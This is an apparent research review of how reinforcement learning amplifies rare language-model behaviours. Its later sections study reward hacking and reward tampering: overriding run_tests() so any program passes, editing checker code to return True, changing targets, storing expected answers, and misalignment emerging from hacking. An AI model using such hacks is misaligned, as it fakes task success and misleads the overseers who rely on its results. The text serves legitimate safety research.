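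Partial credit also helped with the quotation, though less. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 percent, compared with 10 percent under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7 percent. After SFT had raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate, the dense reward produced fewer exact matches than the sparse one. A single wrong letter in the 68-character line lowers the dense reward by only 1.5 percent but eliminates the sparse one, so the dense reward only weakly reinforces correcting a near-miss.

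In Clay and colleagues' experiments, dense rewards worked when the behavior's starting rate was between 0.48 and 3.92 percent, which is common enough for repeated sampling to find it easily. Every version that started with no successes, including the original Qwen3-8B and all those with a suppressed rate, also ended with none under the dense reward. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors with "vanishing support" in the starting model.

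On the competition problem, the suppressed model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But a model that answered 118 every time would earn the same reward, so the reward may have trained the model to settle on that close but incorrect answer.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similarly sharp contrast on a graph-search task. Every algorithm it tested learned when the starting success rate was about 20 percent, but none learned a harder version on which training never sampled a success.

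### Competition from the task itself

In the forest story experiment, no explicit task competed with the hidden word. Prime Intellect also rewarded "silver" in short texts that had to follow up to nine rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The total reward was a weighted average of a visible score for the rules and a hidden score for the word. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same and changed only how it calculated the visible score.

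| How the rules earned reward | Visible score during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the response met every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| For the easiest rule alone | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| If the response met any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| For the share of all rules met | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| For the share of seven rules met | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

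The word spread fastest where the visible score could not improve, either because it was already perfect or because a better score was out of reach. This is because advantages depend only on the word when all responses in a group get the same visible score, so the whole update favors using it. When visible scores vary, much of the update goes to following the rules. Banning the letter "v", which occurs in "silver", also made the word spread more. The ban capped the visible score the model could reach but left the reward for the word in place.

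Telling the model not to write about metals had a similar effect. "Silver" reached liftoff at step 41 with this instruction and step 64 without it, and in a 3B model at steps 53 and 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely even when the prompt forbids writing about them. Another instruction, which allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, sped up liftoff in the 1B model but kept the 3B model from reaching it within 100 steps. This difference is hard to explain simply.

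Differences of ten or twenty steps may also be noise. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran the same RL recipes repeatedly on coding tasks with a loophole and recorded how long it took for half of the rollouts to exploit it. The median time from five runs differed from the median of five other runs of the same recipe by 24 percent on average. They also found that a model that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach 50 percent than one that cheated less often. The two extremes in the table above, 38 and 77 steps, are therefore probably in the right order, but the middle three may not be.

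### The same starting rate under different algorithms

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest starting rates in a controlled comparison. The models had to write out a path through a 17-by-17 maze. The researchers varied the amount of SFT on successful paths to make checkpoints that found a shortest path in from about 1 percent to 0.01 percent of attempts. They then trained each checkpoint with RL, using groups of 16.

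GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, learned well from the higher starting rates but did not learn reliably from the lowest. GRPO's success at intermediate rates depended on the random seed. The new method, TailRL, learned even from a starting rate of 0.01 percent. It maximizes the logarithm of the chance of exceeding each reward level, which gives rarely reached levels more weight, up to 16 times more with groups of 16 rollouts.

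The maze reward gave partial credit for ending closer to the goal, so a checkpoint could improve before it had found any shortest path. Checkpoints with less SFT were presumably also worse at mazes in general. This makes 0.01 percent a poor estimate of how rare a success could be and still be amplified under a fully sparse reward. The comparison between algorithms is more informative. They all started from the same checkpoints with the same group size, and a starting rate too low for one algorithm was high enough for another.

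In the same paper, GRPO lost a behavior that was fairly common and highly rewarded. Qwen3-1.7B had to make slow programs faster, and the reward for a correct program was its speedup. At the start, 74.4 percent of responses were incorrect, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO taught the model to copy the original program. Over 98 percent of responses became correct, but the average reward settled just below 1, whereas it rose to 2.92 under TailRL.

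GRPO can reinforce copying more than writing a faster program, even when the faster program earns a higher reward. Suppose 12 of 16 programs fail and earn 0, three are copies that earn 1, and one runs twice as fast and earns 2. The average reward is 0.31, so each copy has a raw advantage of 0.69 and the fast program has 1.69. The three copies therefore have a larger combined advantage than the fast program, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the proportions. TailRL gives each copy 0.125 and the fast program 1.125, three times the copies' combined total. Attempts at a faster program also often fail and earn nothing, which further favors copying. So a behavior at 2.1 percent disappeared under GRPO even though it earned the most when it worked, while "Tuesday", which had no competing behavior like copying, spread from a measured 0.16 percent.

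### Combining the starting rate with the reward

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast a behavior's growth from both its rarity and its reward while training a large open-weight model. The developers used a growth equation of the same form as the one for two competing behaviors, with the reward gap measured in standard deviations within a group. They estimated the starting rate and the gap from a few dozen scored groups before RL, and fitted the remaining constant on one completed run. The equation correctly predicted whether unwanted habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

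A related equation uses how much each part of the reward varies within groups to predict how much that part will rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the pass@k ceiling. This is good evidence for habits that are already visible before RL, but it doesn't extend to very rare ones. Forty groups of 16 outputs have only a 6 percent chance of containing a behavior that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, so the developers would usually have had no example from which to estimate its frequency or reward.

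Reflection AI used SFT to make a rare behavior more common before trying to amplify it with RL. Its model seldom declined to answer factual questions when it didn't know the answer. The developers ran SFT on a set in which 66 percent of examples were refusals to guess, taken from an earlier checkpoint's own responses. For RL, they kept only questions on which 16 sampled responses did not all earn the same reward. Confident errors fell during RL, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly the same.

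## Learning behaviors that the starting model never shows

RL can sometimes make a rare behavior common enough to amplify without the SFT that Reflection AI used, because an update that reinforces one behavior also changes the rates of others. A behavior that never appears in samples from the starting model can therefore become common if something raises its rate before it first earns a reward. Experiments have found four things that can raise it: credit for partial progress, practice on easier tasks, a few demonstrations from outside the model, and training on a related skill that uses the same weights.

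### Credit for programs that fail

Manufactoria is a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a programming task with an invented language, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In the set of problems they studied most closely, a program must accept a tape only if it contains a given series of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. If those were the 100 test problems, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 with 95 percent confidence.

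RL that rewarded only programs passing every test made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests each program passed. That score rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, but fewer than 0.01 percent of programs still passed every test. After this warm-up, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. The rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly all the test problems.

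Partial credit may have leveled off because crude programs can earn it. For instance, a program that accepts every tape passes every test in which accepting is correct. The all-or-nothing reward gives such a program nothing, but training with it requires a few complete successes, which the warm-up apparently supplied.

Sun and colleagues describe the 450 flat steps as exploration that ends when the model discovers the key strategy, but slow growth from a very low success rate would look much the same. Each step drew 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of 0.01 percent, training would sample a working program about once every 13 steps. A further experiment supports the slow-growth explanation. The researchers stored successful programs and added up to three to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, so training must already have been sampling successes during the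 flat stretch.

The warm-up did not work on a harder set of Manufactoria problems. The share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and the model never completely solved a problem.

### Step-by-step rewards that are all zero

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, the harder graph-search task required Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a named node at the end of one branch. The graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. The methods that failed on this task included two that use dense rewards, given for individual steps, and one that encourages varied answers.

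The step rewards failed because of how the methods calculate them. One method, VinePPO, stops a response after each step and has the model finish it three times. The value of that point is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, and a step's advantage is the change in value from before the step to after it. If every continuation fails, the value is zero both before and after the step, so the advantage is zero. Every step gets a reward, but that reward still depends on complete successes. In Manufactoria, by contrast, the tests score the failed program itself, so a program that passes four tests gets a higher reward than one that passes three, even if the model has never written a correct program.

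A second method, Progress Rewards, lets a different model finish the response. With helper models that solved about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs, about half or more of the steps had nonzero advantages. The trained model still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters, probably because a stronger model can sometimes succeed from a step where the trained model cannot. The method that encourages variety weights failures by how often the model fails, so when nearly every attempt fails, the penalties become large enough to wreck the model's output.

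A dense reward can therefore start learning from zero only if it distinguishes better failures from worse ones and the better failures lead toward a success that the model can reach. The step rewards on the graph task did not meet the first condition without a helper. In the film quotation runs, versions that started at zero stayed there despite a dense reward, which shows that meeting the first condition is not enough.

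### Easier tasks that lead to the hard one

Adding easier graphs worked where step rewards had failed. When half the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, a model trained with ordinary RL that rewarded only correct paths eventually learned to solve the hard graphs too.

One of the helper models is an even clearer example. The researchers had trained it with RL only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65 percent of the hard graphs, on which it had never received a reward. Following a branch to its end, backing up and trying the next one works on graphs of any size, and the same weights produce this procedure on all of them. If the researchers had added the hard graphs to training at that point, nearly every group of responses would have contained a success.

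Very easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections without searching. Both times, the average reward stopped near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so a developer does not need to know in advance which easy tasks teach the right procedure.

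Sun and colleagues found a similar contrast in Manufactoria. They trained two models on some basic problems, then trained one on matching color patterns and the other on comparing tapes as binary numbers. The two kinds of problem were about equally difficult. The model that had practiced pattern matching then mastered the problems about finding a series of colors, while the other made little progress. Practice on one task raises the rate of success on another more when the two share a method.

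### Why progress stalls and then jumps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain mathematically how easy problems can make hard ones learnable. In their model, a problem consists of L steps, and only the right final answer earns a reward. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next step minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is close to Δᴸ, and the strength of the update from problems of that length is proportional to

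Δᴸ(1 − Δ).

The table shows Δᴸ for three lengths, with the same Δ for each, although in the model Δ is lower for longer problems.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.003% | 3 in 100 trillion |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

At Δ = 0.5, a model trained only on 45-step problems would have nothing to learn from. If training also includes 5-step problems, attempts at those succeed often enough to raise Δ, and because the model uses the same weights for all lengths, Δ rises for the 45-step problems too. By the time Δ reaches 0.9, almost one in 100 attempts at a 45-step problem succeeds, although success on such problems has contributed almost nothing to training.

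The factor 1 − Δ accounts for the plateaus. As the model masters the short problems, Δ approaches 1 and the updates from them fade. If the next problems are much longer, the model's success rate on them is still negligible, so Δ rises very slowly. Once the model begins to solve the longer problems, the rewards from them speed up learning and the success rate jumps. When the lengths are closer together, the model starts to solve the longer problems while the shorter ones still contribute strong updates, so the plateau is much shorter.

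The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on multiplication with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Training only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers brought accuracy above 90 percent within 100 steps. When they trained only on five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero throughout. When they mixed all lengths from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the next shorter length. When they included only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled between lengths, and accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero.

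The starting model also matters. Qwen3-4B-Base learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication when trained on each length alone, while the other model did not learn five-digit multiplication this way.

The theory assumes that the model can already perform each step almost perfectly and that hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. A hard problem that requires an unfamiliar step would not become easier in this way.

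### Combining known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses single steps that the researchers taught the model before RL. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or reversing it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, using SFT on the model's own correct answers. They then ran RL on problems that apply two functions in a row, and tested the model on functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

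After RL on pairs of nested functions, accuracy on three nested functions rose from 5 to about 30 percent, and on four from 1 to 15 percent, although RL had never rewarded either. RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90 percent but left accuracy on three or more near zero. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting. Afterward none did, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

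These starting rates were above zero, so RL could have amplified existing successes. The pass@k results are harder to explain that way. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 points at pass@1,024. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting models caught up as k rose.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic arithmetic of Countdown with SFT and then ran RL only on strings. Its accuracy on problems with three numbers was 35 percent, compared with 17 percent without the RL stage. It solved about 6 percent of problems with four numbers, while the other models solved almost none. A model without the Countdown SFT failed completely. RL had improved how the model combined steps, but the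 model had to know the steps already.

Later work disagrees about how much RL contributes. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of the same functions and also finds that RL greatly improves accuracy on nested problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five subproblems helped only if the earlier SFT had included some chains of two, even though the model could already solve each subproblem by itself. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* uses a programming task on which the starting model scored zero, and likewise attributes the ability to combine steps to the supervised stage.

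The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on the shortest possible combinations, while *Select and Improve* ran it on longer ones. A model that has never combined two steps may have almost no chance of combining three, so the chains of two in the SFT data could have taught the model to combine steps, as two-function problems did during RL in Yuan and colleagues' study. This remains a guess, because the two studies also used different tasks. Results in mathematics are less favorable. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through RL usually failed on problems that required both, which matches the failure of RL on single functions.

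RL may also teach a model to combine familiar steps into shortcuts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of symbols and could check every rewrite it made. RL first made the model more reliable at applying single rules. The model then began to merge several rules into one valid step. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B rarely produced such merged solutions in 1,024 attempts before RL, but could produce them within 16 attempts afterward.

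### A few solutions from a teacher

If a model has no easier version of a task to practice on, a developer can show it some solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with just 20 mathematics problems. They sampled the starting model 256 times on each candidate problem, then picked ten that it solved only rarely and ten just beyond what it could solve. A stronger model wrote the solutions. The researchers trained the starting model on them with SFT, then used ordinary GRPO on a larger set of problems. They repeated the procedure three times.

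Across five starting models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to solve 170 test problems in 256 attempts each. After training, it solved 90 of these but failed on about 21 that it had solved before, leaving 101 unsolved. The gains far outnumber the losses, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The teacher's solutions covered none of these test problems, so the improvement must have generalized from other problems.

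It is less certain that the models learned new mathematics. DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model solved only 15 percent of MATH500 on one attempt before training, compared with 50 percent for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such a low score suggests the test understated the model's ability, because of a limit on response length or a strict answer format. The teacher's solutions may then have taught the model to finish within the limit and use the right format. The new procedure also both adds solutions and selects harder problems for RL, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

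### From flattery to reward tampering

The same routes can lead to unwanted behavior. The best-known demonstration is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which used models that are now several generations old. Denison and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, without the usual training against harmful behavior, and then trained it on a series of tasks that it could game. The early tasks rewarded flattery and agreeing with a user's opinions, and later ones rewarded editing a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then tested the model on a task where it could edit the code that computed its reward. In their tests, the model never edited this code before training on the series, but sometimes did afterward.

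In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the series with GPT-4o-mini. They used expert iteration, which samples responses, keeps those with high rewards and runs SFT on them. They saw no reward tampering in three runs of the standard version of this method. Two of the runs did not reach the later tasks because the model produced fewer than ten successful examples of the first kind of checklist editing, too few to train on.

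They then changed how the model generated its training examples. The model could make up to five attempts in a row, and after each one it saw its reward and wrote down how it might do better. The total amount of generated text stayed the same. In two of three runs, the trained model tampered with its reward in rare cases, on a single attempt and without any reflection.

Reflection probably helped because it made the intermediate steps more common. On the harder checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but it cheated in 2 percent of the sequences in which it could reflect and try again. Even at 0.03 percent per attempt, about the highest rate compatible with 10,000 failures, ten separate attempts would include a cheat only 0.3 percent of the time. But reflection alone never produced reward tampering, which appeared only after training on the earlier tasks.

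The follow-up confirms that a model can start to tamper with its reward after training that never rewarded tampering, and shows that the result depends on the model and the method. The failure of the standard method does not refute the 2024 result, because GPT-4o-mini had been through safety training, the runs were small, and the follow-up replaced the original political opinions task with a philosophical version. In both studies, gaming was the only way to earn a high reward. Ordinary training data would also offer honest ways, which would compete with the early gaming steps.

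EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also provides evidence that learning one exploit can lead to another. It uses coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. SFT on some exploits made models use others that were not in the training data. Qwen models did this only when the prompt asked them to hack, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did it with or without such a prompt. Whether models move on to new exploits without being asked to hack therefore seems to vary between model families.

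### The rarest step on a rewarded path

Suppose a behavior requires four changes in a model, and each appears in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts once the model has learned the one before. The starting model would show the complete behavior about once in a trillion samples, so a run of 51,200 rollouts would almost certainly not include it. But if each change earns its own reward, a run of that size at each stage would sample the next change about 51 times. Even under the slowest growth law, in which each stage takes about 1,000 steps, learning all four changes would take about 4,000 steps, compared with about a trillion to learn the complete behavior directly.

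In such a case, the rarest step on the path limits RL. That step occurs 1 time in 1,000, which is a billion times as often as the final behavior. Foster and colleagues have a similar result for algorithms that explore from partial responses, where the amount of work required depends on the largest increase in probability needed at any single token.

The argument holds only if every step earns some reward and learning each step makes the next more likely. If only the complete behavior earns a reward, the relevant rate is again one in a trillion. A single missing step also prevents the model from learning the full behavior. GPT-4o-mini, for example, produced too few edited checklists to continue, and in another case the model learned from graphs with two-node branches to look up answers instead of searching.

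For the same reason, a developer cannot find the rarest step by sampling only the starting model. Those samples measure the rate of the first step, but the rates of later steps depend on what the model has learned by then. The model trained on small graphs solved 65 percent of the large ones, and a developer could not have predicted this from the starting model, which failed every attempt at them.

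## Reward hacking that begins rare and becomes dominant

In the experiments with planted words and film lines, researchers chose an output and rewarded the model for producing it. In reward hacking, by contrast, the developer rewards passing the tests, and the hack has to compete with honest solutions that earn the same reward. Several groups have tracked such hacks from the starting model to the end of RL, and some of the hacks grew from well under 1 percent of responses to most of them.

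### A trick that works on every problem

One experiment used LeetCode problems with a flaw in the grading. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show its code. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so a program could pass by defining a version that accepts anything. Before RL, Qwen3-4B did this, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its responses. The researchers then ran GRPO for 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step, and the model learned the hack in about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems, the trained model hacked in about 79 percent of responses. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests.

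At a rate of 0.09 percent, the chance that the first 20 steps contain no attempt is 1 percent. Some attempts would have failed to earn the reward, but even if half failed, the chance of no rewarded hack in those steps is only 10 percent. So the model had probably sampled the hack long before it became common, and most of the delay was the time the hack took to grow more frequent, as it was for "Tuesday" in the forest stories.

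The same few lines of code work on all of these problems, so reinforcing the hack on one can make it more likely on the others. EleutherAI had more trouble than it expected getting models to learn to hack through RL. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. Another possible reason is that EleutherAI used 26 kinds of flawed checker. An exploit specific to one kind earns a reward on only a fraction of the problems, so training reinforces it less often.

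Before-and-after rates are harder to find for large production models. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks with several steps of tool use and opportunities to cheat. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites hacking rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. But R1-Zero came from RL on a base model, and DeepSeek-V3 came from separate post-training of the same base model. The 0.6 percent is therefore not R1-Zero's rate before RL, and the comparison cannot show how much of the difference RL caused.

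### A few cheats in the fine-tuning data

A starting model can pick up a hack from its SFT data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) tests this with a version of Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by making the check always return "True". The training reward depends mainly on whether the check passes. The researchers separately compare each answer with the original puzzle to count cheats exactly.

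The first experiment ran RL on eight models without any extra SFT. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

In the next experiment, the researchers ran SFT before RL, using solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it occasionally cheated. The researchers kept every solution that passed the check, as is common practice, so about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 examples were cheats. After SFT, the models' cheating rates were still close to zero. During RL, most of the larger models began to exploit the check within 100 steps, and the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96 percent of the time when it always took the most likely token and 85 percent of the time at temperature 1.

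The researchers then removed the cheats, fewer than 200 examples, from the SFT data and repeated the RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and its rate of correct answers rose to about 78 percent. In the earlier run, those examples had led the model to cheat almost constantly by the end.

The 1.2 percent figure is a share of the training data, and the resulting starting rate of cheating was lower. The cheats may also have been concentrated on hard puzzles, since o4-mini cheated when it was stuck. If the trained models learned the same pattern, they would have cheated mainly where their honest attempts failed, which is where a cheat gets the largest advantage.

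The same data did not affect all models equally. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout RL, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. To test whether such models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on SFT sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. Models trained on sets with more cheats began to hack sooner. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 percent with all three sets. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent set and at roughly 45 to 52 percent with the other two.

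Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20 percent after SFT on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached 80 percent after SFT on 100 cheats among 2,000. The proportion of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number. The larger set also gave the model much more practice at honest solutions, which would have made cheats less likely to displace them during RL.

SFT also influenced which hack the models learned. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheats changed the checking code, a method that o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from RL alone, changed the target every time. A developer who measured only the rate of edits to the checking code would have missed the 3B model's hack.

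Training on this puzzle also made a different hack more common on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and looked for programs that simply stored the expected answers. Among Qwen3-8B's programs that passed the visible tests, 3 percent did this after SFT and 17 percent did after RL on the puzzle.

Supervised fine-tuning on model outputs can also pass a habit from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes such a loop behind ChatGPT's goblin habit, in which OpenAI fine-tuned new models on outputs from models that already had the habit. A behavior that was rare in the first starting model could therefore be fairly common in the next.

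### Describing the hack before rewarding it

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's production coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The bad behavior included cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety-related code, according to Khalifa and colleagues. The researchers had first described the hacks to the models, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents added to the training data, so the models did not have to discover them unaided.

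In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiments with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt did not mention the hacks, the original models never used them. This suggests that the descriptions were needed because RL might otherwise have had nothing to reinforce.

For the version with documents, the researchers generated about 70,000 fictional news articles, research papers and blog posts about three ways to cheat on coding tests. One was to end the program early with a signal that normally means success. After training on the documents, models mentioned these hacks in 25 to 30 percent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent before. They also began to use the hacks in coding tasks, but extremely rarely, so the documents had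 taught them how to hack without giving them much tendency to do it.

This was enough for RL to amplify hacking in two of the four models. Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B each learned to hack in both runs, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B did not learn to in either. But all four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told the models not to use them. GPT-OSS could therefore learn these hacks through RL once they were common enough or easy enough to find.

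The resistance of the GPT-OSS models is hard to explain. OpenAI had already post-trained them, while the Olmo models had only been pretrained before they were trained on the documents and briefly instruction-tuned. EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS models generalized hacking to new exploits more readily than Qwen models did, so they are not generally resistant.

Golechha and colleagues also measured wider misalignment, as the average rate of bad behavior over six evaluations. In the Olmo runs with documents, this rate ended between 5.7 and 12.8 percent. Much of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, on which one Olmo 7B run scored 65 percent. The increase over identical RL in which the hacks did not work was clear for Olmo 32B and less certain for Olmo 7B. The documents alone had raised the average for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any RL, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not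 seen in their model. Misalignment can thus rise along with a hack, but these results give no reliable way to predict how much, even when the hack becomes dominant.

### One starting model, many onset times

*SimHack* provides the most evidence on when hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B in 325 runs, using 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. Most runs used the run_tests() loophole. Onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks, did not simply follow the starting rate. It varied widely among runs that began from the same model, depending on the number of rollouts, the learning rate and the order of the problems.

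Onset came sooner with more rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues suggest that extra rollouts make a rare hack more likely to appear and be reinforced. However, they counted onset in steps, and a step of 16 problems uses 1,024 rollouts at 64 per problem, compared with 256 at the default of 16 per problem. The run with 64 would have to reach onset in less than a quarter of the steps to use fewer rollouts in total. The finding therefore fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the total number of rollouts matters much more than the number per problem.

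Reward hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard problems are left for later, when few honest solutions are available to compete with the hack. Prime Intellect's rewarded word likewise spread faster when the visible task was too hard for the model. Developers may overlook this danger because they often put easy problems first to help a model learn, and the previous section gave good reasons for doing so.

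The order of problems can have a large effect on when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues designed four orders to delay hacking, and in real runs it began 96.6 percent later on average than under four ordinary orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began. All eight orders used the same problems, so a developer could not have used the starting rate of hacking to predict which runs would stay honest nearly twice as long.

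### Simulating a run in advance

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, to predict the onset of reward hacking before a run begins. For each problem, it tracks only the chances that a response will be correct, a hack or something else, without running a language model. It can forecast onset for the run_tests() loophole, for example.

1. The researchers sample the starting model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems and record the share of responses in each category.
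2. The simulator converts the shares of correct responses and hacks into log-odds relative to the third category.
3. At each simulated step, it takes the problems that the recipe would use and draws the planned number of responses for each, according to the current chances.
4. It gives every response a reward and calculates its advantage within the group, as GRPO does.
5. It uses these advantages to adjust the log-odds for all 992 problems, including those that the step did not use.
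6. After the last step, it notes when hacks first made up half of the responses. It repeats the whole simulation 100 times to produce a range of likely onset times.

Step 5 is the part that the simulator has to learn from real training runs. If Δ is the change in one problem's log-odds since the start, then, leaving out a term that smooths the updates over time, the new value is

Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η is the learning rate. The term b is the direct push from the responses in the current batch, and A makes earlier changes grow or fade. Both depend on which problems produced correct answers or hacks, and on how strongly those problems influence the one in question.

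Estimating that influence separately for every pair of problems would take about a million numbers. The simulator instead gives each problem two short lists of numbers for each behavior. The first describes how reinforcing the behavior on that problem affects other problems, and the second describes how that problem responds to changes elsewhere. Multiplying one problem's first list by another's second list gives the influence of the one on the other.

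The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B under a single recipe, then used it to predict the onset for Qwen3-4B under eight recipes. The predicted median differed from the real one by 11.3 percent on average, and the simulator put the eight recipes in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave the average error of about 24 percent mentioned earlier and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator probably did better because chance affects a median of 100 simulated runs much less than a median of five real ones.

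Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Deng and colleagues assign the last step to any run that never reaches onset, so the model probably never reached the point of hacking in half of its rollouts, and both methods predicted that. Over the other seven recipes, the average error was 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the five real runs. The result is still good, but it rests on eight recipes in one environment.

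A developer would need a lot of data to make such a forecast. The initial sampling took about a million responses, 17 times as many as an average run in the dataset. The method also requires completed runs on the same problems with the same loophole. Deng and colleagues were able to use a smaller model for these runs, and their ten reference runs took less computing time than three runs of Qwen3-4B. For a second loophole, they refitted the simulator on runs in which models had learned that loophole.

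The simulator also has trouble with hacks too rare to appear in the initial samples. The log-odds of zero are undefined, so the simulator replaces a measured rate of zero with a small positive number. The forecast for an unseen hack then depends partly on the number the researchers choose.

### How a rarer hack can overtake a common one

In the second loophole, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program that passes only those tests gets the full reward. Many of the programs that did this were ordinary incorrect solutions, but others stored the expected answers. For a problem about coloring a grid, one program returned the correct number for three particular grid sizes and zero for any other. At the start, programs that stored answers were much rarer than ordinary incorrect solutions, but they came to dominate training.

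Deng and colleagues do not test why, but a difference in reliability could explain it. A faulty method that passes one problem's examples by luck may fail on the next problem, while storing the answers works on any problem whose examples are visible.

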